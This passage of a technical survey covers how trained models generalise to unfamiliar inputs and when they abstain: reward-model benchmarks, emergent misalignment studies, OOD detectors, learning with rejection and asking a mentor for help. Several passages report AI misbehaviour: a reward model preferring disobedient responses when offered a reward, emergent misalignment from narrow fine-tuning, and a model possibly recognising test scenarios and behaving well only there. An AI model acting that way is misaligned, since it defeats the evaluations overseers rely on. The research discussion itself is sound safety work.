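A *reward model* is closer to the classifiers discussed so far, because it chooses which of two responses follows an instruction better. Developers use its judgements to train other models. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of source and target datasets to study how reward models judge instructions unlike those in their training data. They were concerned that people can check simple tasks but not the hardest ones, so a reward model would have to apply what it learned from simple tasks to the hardest ones.

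Most of the pairs involve a large change in subject, difficulty, language, context or response quality. The others test for a specific mistake, such as preferring flattering answers, or preferring short answers after training on examples where the better answer was always shorter. ChatGPT generated all or part of most datasets. A student who checked seven datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average.

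LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, did well on many of the large changes. After fine-tuning on Python problems, it chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After fine-tuning on easy visual puzzles, it reached 75% on much harder ones. But it often failed on instructions that looked ordinary. When an instruction mentioned a reward of $100 for disobeying it, the model chose the disobedient response. It also chose accurate answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones, and it repeated common human misconceptions.

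Adding a sentence about $100 did more harm than switching from Python to history, though it seems a much smaller change. The training examples fit both "follows the instruction" and "resembles a typical response on the internet", and both rules also work for history questions. Clymer and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B's choices matched a simple rule, picking the response that the original model predicted better, on 70% of target examples, but were correct on only 66%. Lack of ability doesn't explain the errors, because fine-tuning on examples from the target usually brought accuracy close to 100%.

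Larger models did better across the big changes of subject or difficulty, but not on the tests for specific mistakes. Clymer and colleagues suggested, with only weak evidence, that fine-tuning tends to pick up features that are common in pretraining data. The later work on personas in GPT-4o fits this suggestion.

### What counted as far, and who decided?

These studies use "distance" for quite different things, and some of the choices came after the results.

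| Study | What makes an input far | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | format and realism of the test | by judgement, without a measurement |
| Betley and co-authors | topic | by judgement, with coding as the only near topic |
| Li and colleagues | activations before fine-tuning | formula the same throughout, layer picked for the best fit |
| Askin and colleagues | topic and task | built into the datasets |
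| Clymer and colleagues | subject, difficulty, format or a misleading cue | built into the pairs, with 15 pairs later selected for poor results |

Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in the GENIES benchmark for variety and because ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on them, so low scores on the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often reward models fail in general. The best of seven methods did little or no better than guessing on six of the 15 pairs.

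*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 56 questions to test for emergent misalignment. Of these, 48 are pre-registered, meaning that researchers committed to them before seeing the results. Pre-registration prevents anyone from picking the questions with the most alarming answers, but it doesn't establish how far each question is from the fine-tuning data.

The results of the midtraining study and those on emergent misalignment therefore don't contradict each other. The midtraining study found that an effect faded across an informal ranking of tests, while emergent misalignment spread from one topic to another. Prompts closer to the training data in task, format or activations usually showed more emergent misalignment. A stricter test would choose the layer and the distance formula on some models and datasets, then use them to predict the ranking of prompts on others.

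### Wider training sets

If trained behaviour weakens with distance, developers can try to bring the training data closer to the situations that matter most. A model trained mainly on ordinary chats might one day have to decide whether to accept being shut down, or what to do with control over important systems. The argument for wider alignment training is that training should include such decisions, because good behaviour in chats may not extend to them. The examples should also vary in details that shouldn't matter, such as setting or conversation length, so that the model doesn't tie the behaviour to those details.

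Mixing ordinary examples into harmful training data can help keep the harmful behavior from spreading to other inputs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on half harmful advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned in general, with a rate of 18%, and the paper attributes the low rates to the chat data. Such data include examples of how to answer other questions, which the narrow datasets lack.

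It is harder to extend good behaviour to high-stakes decisions. The documents in the midtraining study described such decisions in many settings and genres, but training on them had no consistent effect on the agentic tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour might work better than stories about it, and Korbak and co-authors list them among the options to try. It is also hard to cover enough situations in training. If situations differed in only ten respects with three possibilities each, there would be 59,049 combinations, and a thousand training scenarios would cover less than 2% of them. The model would have to extrapolate correctly to the rest.

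Wider training also leaves fewer useful tests. Once developers train on scenarios about blackmail or shutdown, a good score on similar scenarios no longer shows that the model behaves well in situations it hasn't trained on. The model might also learn to recognise such scenarios as tests and behave well only there. Developers can hold some scenarios back, but the most important ones are both the most useful for training and the most informative as tests. Clymer and colleagues faced a smaller version of this conflict in their benchmark, where they restrict the use of extra generated training examples because these could remove the differences between source and target that they wanted to study.

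## Can distance show when a prediction should not be trusted?

A nearest-neighbour classifier computes an input's distances to the training examples, copies the label of the nearest one and discards the distances. We could instead use them to warn that a prediction may be wrong. In the earlier example on a line, with class A between 0 and 1 and class B between 5 and 6, an input at 3 is two units from both classes. That distance can't settle the input's label, but it is a reason to abstain. Distance only has to be larger, on the whole, for inputs the classifier gets wrong than for those it gets right to be useful as a warning.

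### The deep nearest-neighbour detector

Most detectors of this kind measure distance between a trained network's features, because distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to what an image shows. In 2022, Sun and co-authors introduced a simple version, which *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* applies to radar images. The user supplies a trained network, $n$ reference inputs from the training distribution, a number $k$, and the share $\alpha$ of familiar inputs that the detector may wrongly flag.

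1. Run each reference input $x_i$ through the network and keep the outputs of the last hidden layer, $\varphi(x_i)$.
2. Divide these features by their length, which gives $z_i = \varphi(x_i)/\|\varphi(x_i)\|$.
3. Compute the distance from each $z_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the reference inputs.
4. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)n$ as the threshold. With 10,000 reference inputs and $\alpha = 1\%$, this is the 9,900th.
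5. Encode and normalise a new input in the same way, and flag it if its distance to the $k$-th nearest reference input is above the threshold.

Setting the threshold requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but $\alpha$ controls only the rate of false alarms. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches depends on where the network maps them.

After normalisation, only the direction of the features matters. For a ReLU network without biases, scaling up an image therefore leaves the detector's distance unchanged, even though it can make the network almost certain of its label. The disadvantage is that normalisation discards the length of the features, which Kang and colleagues found shrinks on many unfamiliar inputs.

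The choice of $k$ matters most for rare classes. If the reference set contains only 50 bicycles and $k$ is 100, every bicycle's 100th neighbour must be something else, and the detector may flag all bicycles as unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) describes this confusion between rare known classes and unknown objects as a common problem in street scenes. This confusion is also why recognising novelty can take far more data than naming the nearest category.

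In the radar experiments, the networks learned ten classes of target from simulated images with heavy random noise added. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $k = 1$, the detector flagged between 1.3% and 1.6% of new images of the same kind. It also flagged all the images in two easy cases, 7,200 photographs of small objects and 7,200 images of pure noise.

### Novel inputs with familiar features

The detector fails if the network maps a novel input to the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call *feature collapse*. Suppose $\varphi(x) = \varphi(a)$ for some reference input $a$. Then $x$ is no further from its $k$-th neighbour than $a$ is from its own, so the detector flags $x$ only if it would also flag $a$. No other detector that uses only these features can separate the two inputs either.

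This could happen with the images of a digit above a vehicle, where the networks learned to use only the digit. If such a network's features contain no information about the vehicle, a 0 above a truck has the same features as the familiar 0 above a car, so the detector does not flag it.

Feature collapse is hard to avoid because a good feature map also brings unseen inputs close to the training data. The circular coordinates did this for times of day, and the predictions were correct. The network that ignores the vehicle does the same, but its predictions are right only if the vehicle doesn't matter. The distance after the map is small in both cases.

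One possible remedy is to require the distance between any two inputs' features to be at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the inputs. This prevents collapse, but it also forces the network to keep differences that have nothing to do with the class.

Another remedy is to train on examples of novelty. Hölle and colleagues paste unfamiliar objects into street photographs and train a small classifier to distinguish their features from familiar ones. If it sees both kinds equally often, its output gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio

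$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar features. An ordinary classifier is overconfident where it has few examples of either kind, so theirs also estimates how much evidence it has. On five benchmarks, the method had an average false positive rate of 2.5%, the lowest among the methods they compared. But it still depends on the pasted objects resembling the ones that a car will really meet, and it can't recover a difference that the features have lost.

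Detectors can also miss a small but important change. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a test with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent hand over control to an expert whenever a detector raised an alarm. Some established detectors did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the detectors were designed to catch.

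Two simple rules did best. In one, the agent asks for help when its most likely action has a low probability, and in the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every time step. The second rule works because an agent with the wrong goal keeps playing without finishing the level, so it eventually asks. That rule would not help in a game where reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

### Is the input unfamiliar, or is the label wrong?

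Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss errors and flag correct predictions. A blurry digit that could be a 1 or a 7 may lie very close to several training examples, but its label is still doubtful. A network can also be right about inputs unlike any it has seen.

The radar study compared the two questions directly. It tested the networks on simulated images without the added noise and on real measured images of the same ten classes. The table gives the accuracy of four networks on the images the detector flagged and on the rest, with $k = 1$.

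| Network | Clean simulated, flagged | Clean simulated, not flagged | Measured, flagged | Measured, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.2% | 98.9% | 52.2% | 76.3% |
| B | 91.7% | 83.2% | 68.6% | 84.7% |
| C | 98.3% | 99.9% | 72.3% | 82.8% |
| D | 93.2% | 96.1% | 77.8% | 91.7% |

The detector flagged at least 48% of the clean simulated images but at most 32% of the measured ones, although every network was more accurate on the simulated images. The clean images were probably unfamiliar because they lacked the noise that the networks had always seen in training, and its absence made them easier to classify. On a small set of images taken from a steeper angle, the detector flagged the most images for network D, which was also the most accurate.

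*Latent space analysis* concludes that the detector can't replace a measure of accuracy. That is clearly true for comparisons between datasets. Within the measured images, though, accuracy was 10 to 24 percentage points lower on flagged images than on the rest, so the flags did give some information about errors.

A network's own confidence is often a more direct sign of errors. Plaut and co-authors tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In the models fine-tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer didn't match how often it was right. Answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct, especially in more capable models. A model that gives 90% to all its correct answers and 80% to all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but we could still use its probabilities to find every error.

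### Neighbourhood invariance

*Neighbourhood invariance* is a measure of whether labels are likely to be right that doesn't ask how familiar an input is. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, introduced it under the name in their title. They alter a test input $x$ in several ways and compute the share of altered versions that receive the most common label:

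$$\mathrm{NI}(x) = \max_j \Pr_{x' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x') = j\big].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $q$ produces the altered versions, for example by erasing a random patch of an image or translating a sentence into another language and back. Ng and colleagues use ten versions of each input. If a network labels eight of them "cat" and two "dog", the input's score is 0.8. The network's score on a test set is the average over its inputs. Computing this score requires no labels, training data or access to the network's weights.

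They computed this score for more than 3,000 networks on more than 100 pairs of source and target. The tasks covered image classification, product reviews and logical relations between sentences. Networks with higher scores tended to be more accurate on the target, and the score outperformed the alternatives in all but one comparison. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites it as a measure that still works on out-of-distribution data where other methods fail.

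High invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a classifier that gives every input the same label has a perfect invariance score. Ng and colleagues avoided such cases by keeping only networks that fitted their training data about equally well. They also trained some networks on partly random labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies, which may have made good and bad networks easier to tell apart. They tested the score against average accuracy on a test set, so their results don't establish how well it identifies individual errors.

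On the line, warnings based on the score differ from those based on distance. Suppose the classifier's boundary is at 3 and we alter inputs by up to half a unit. The score is about one half at 3 but 1 at both 2 and −10, because all altered versions of those two inputs get the label A. If the true boundary is at 1.5, the label at 2 is wrong, but the score does not show it.

### Learning with rejection

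These methods can work well in practice, but none of them guarantees a low error rate on arbitrary inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser and co-authors prove such a guarantee for a learner that may abstain. They assume that the true rule belongs to a known set of rules with VC dimension $d$. The learner receives $n$ labelled source examples and $n$ unlabelled target inputs, which can come from any distribution or even from an adversary. In outline, the method is:

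1. Pick a rule $h$ that fits the source examples.
2. Look for another rule in the set that also fits them but disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the target inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat the search on the remaining target inputs until it finds nothing.

The true rule also fits the source examples. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the target inputs that it still labels, the true rule would meet the search criteria, and the search would continue. When the search stops, $h$ is therefore wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of these inputs.

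Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the target inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. No round rejects any of the source examples, so by learning theory the rejection rate on new source inputs is at most about $d/(\epsilon n)$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\epsilon = \sqrt{d/n}$, the target error and the source rejection rate are both of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, getting both to 5% takes roughly $400d$ source examples, compared with about $20d$ to reach 5% error when there is no shift.

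Suppose the candidates on the line are all thresholds with A on the left, and many target inputs fill the gap between the classes. A threshold near 1 and another near 5 both fit the source. The first disagrees with a boundary at 3 on nearly all of the gap below 3, and the second on nearly all of the gap above it, so the learner abstains across nearly the whole gap. At −10 it predicts A, because every threshold that fits the source gives that label. If we add rules with another boundary on the cold side, the learner also abstains at −10 when enough target inputs lie there. The decision depends on whether the candidate rules disagree, not on distance.

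However, the learner may have to reject most of the target. Its rejection rate on the target can exceed its rate on the source by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. This distance is 1 if the entire target lies in an unseen region. With the XOR rule among the candidates, the learner would reject every photograph with a yellow corner. If the candidates are as varied as the set of all large neural networks, some of them will give different labels to almost any unfamiliar input, and searching the set reliably is also computationally hard.

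### Testable learning with distribution shift

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner refuse the whole target instead of individual inputs. The learner again receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, runs a test on them, and either refuses or returns a classifier. With high probability, any classifier it returns has low error on the target. The learner must also return a classifier, with high probability, when source and target inputs have the same distribution, which rules out a learner that always refuses.

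They make stronger assumptions about the source so that their algorithms run in a reasonable time. One of their main cases is a *halfspace*, a rule that puts one class on each side of a flat boundary, with Gaussian source inputs. Enough source examples determine the direction of this boundary almost exactly. If the learned boundary passes through the origin and is off by 0.01 radians, it can mislabel an input 10 units from the origin only if that input lies within about 0.1 units of the boundary. A test therefore only needs to check whether many target inputs are close to the learned boundary or extremely far out, not whether source and target match in every respect.

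Refusing the whole target can discard a classifier that would have labeled most inputs correctly. Suppose 80% of target inputs on the line come from the familiar parts of A and B and 20% are spread evenly over the gap. Depending on the true threshold, a boundary at 3 could be wrong on up to 10% of all inputs, and any other boundary has a higher worst-case error. A learner that guarantees an error below 5% must therefore refuse the whole target, while the method of Goldwasser and co-authors could label the familiar 80% and abstain on the rest. The true boundary might even be exactly at 3, in which case the refused classifier would make no errors, but the learner can't determine this without target labels.

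### Asking a mentor for help

Abstention is easier to accept if someone else can make the decision. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a sequence of $T$ situations and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. A wrong action may cause a catastrophe, a mistake that nobody can repair, so the agent can't learn by trying everything. It has to decide when the mentor's earlier advice still applies.

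Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in situation $s$, and let $\mu(s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. The *local generalisation* assumption is that for some constant $L$ and all situations $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|s - s'\| .$$

In other words, using the advice for $s'$ in situation $s$ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. With $L = 0.1$, using advice from a situation half a unit away raises the probability of catastrophe by at most five percentage points.

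This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in 10,000 sections, and the safer of two actions varies unpredictably from one section to the next. With $L = 1$, a wrong action raises the risk of catastrophe by only 0.0025% on average. If the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps, it must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is then about one in 77,000, although the mentor would always have been safe.

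They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the algorithm. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent searches its stored advice for a situation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

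By local generalisation, a mistake now adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$, because the mentor chose that action in a situation no more than $\varepsilon$ away. If the learning algorithm makes $R$ mistakes on average, the total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon R$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes each mistake less costly but leads to more questions, whose number can grow like $1/\varepsilon^n$ when a situation has $n$ features. With a suitable $\varepsilon$, the total added risk is of order

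$$L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\, d \log T ,$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the set of policies. The share of steps on which the agent asks falls like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The result with VC dimension requires that the situations not be too concentrated in one place. If an adversary can choose them freely, the set of policies must satisfy a stricter condition.

As $T$ grows, both the total added risk and the share of questions go to zero. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions affect which situations come next. In the long run, such an agent does almost as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor performs poorly.

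The number of features strongly affects these rates. Halving the share of questions takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten. With ten features, the factor $T^{-1/22}\log T$ doesn't start to fall until $T$ is above 3.6 billion. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that safe learning is possible in principle than as a guide to how much supervision a real system needs.

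### When the distance is misleading

Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But suppose the risk jumps at 3 mm, and the agent compares spots only by size. If the mentor has said that a 2.9 mm spot needs no treatment, the agent may consider a 3.1 mm spot familiar and not ask the mentor about it. No constant $L$ fits such a jump, because sizes on either side of it can be arbitrarily close. An encoding that placed the two spots far apart would restore the assumption, but whoever designs it has to know that 3 mm is the critical size.

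The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant advice, which an OOD detector might supply, and not the encoding or $L$. The algorithm can tolerate a consistent error of scale. If the detector reports at least a tenth of the true distance, a mistake adds a risk of at most $10L\varepsilon$, which still shrinks with $\varepsilon$. Feature collapse is more serious because the detector can report a distance of zero when the true distance is large, and the guarantee then fails. Plaut acknowledges that exact distances are unrealistic and considers it an open question whether standard detectors measure a suitable kind of similarity.

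Distance can also limit risk when there is no mentor. Plaut describes a theorem by Liaw and Plaut (2026) for an agent that chooses between its trained policy and a safe fallback worth 0. They assume the policy's expected reward is positive at one fully familiar point and changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance (the Lipschitz condition). For example, if the expected reward is 1 at that point and falls by at most 0.5 per unit, it can't be negative within two units. The agent tries its policy near the familiar point, extends the region as the time horizon allows, and uses the fallback further out. Its average loss compared with the best possible choices goes to zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

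Language models can also abstain without measuring distance. Bonagiri and co-authors told 12 models they could quit a task and listed when to do so, such as when the models couldn't rule out harm. Over 144 simulated tasks, safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Plaut notes that the study had no control prompt that mentioned safety without the option to quit, so the safety warning may explain part of the gain.

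### Making abstention the default

Kang and colleagues made a network abstain without a separate detector by using the fact that predictions tend to move towards the best constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. A label that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p - 4(1-p)$, so giving a label beats abstaining only when $p$ is above 80%.

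They trained a network to predict the score of each option, including abstention, and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for each class is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5,$$

and for abstention it is 0. A network that has drifted all the way to the constant guess therefore abstains. An ordinary classifier has no such default, because abstention is never the correct answer in its training data.

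The predicted score of the leading class can fall below 0 before it reaches the constant. If it starts at 1 and moves in a straight line towards a constant of −3.5, it drops below 0 after 22% of the way. If the penalty for a wrong label were only 1 point, the constant would be −0.8 and the score would have to move 56% of the way.

On four image datasets, the score-predicting network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The two scored about the same on familiar images, but the less familiar the images were, the more the score-predicting network outscored the classifier. Its scores were also fairly close to those of a classifier with an ideal confidence threshold, which Kang and colleagues had calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves.

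The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it had no rule for abstaining when its confidence was low. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not better than the best existing ones, and that they wanted to show how the choice of loss affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The method also does not protect against feature collapse.

The best constant guess also depends on how common the classes are. If one class makes up 90% of the training data, always choosing it scores an average of $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ points, which is better than abstaining. To make abstention the best constant guess again, the designer would have to raise the penalty for a wrong label above 9 points.
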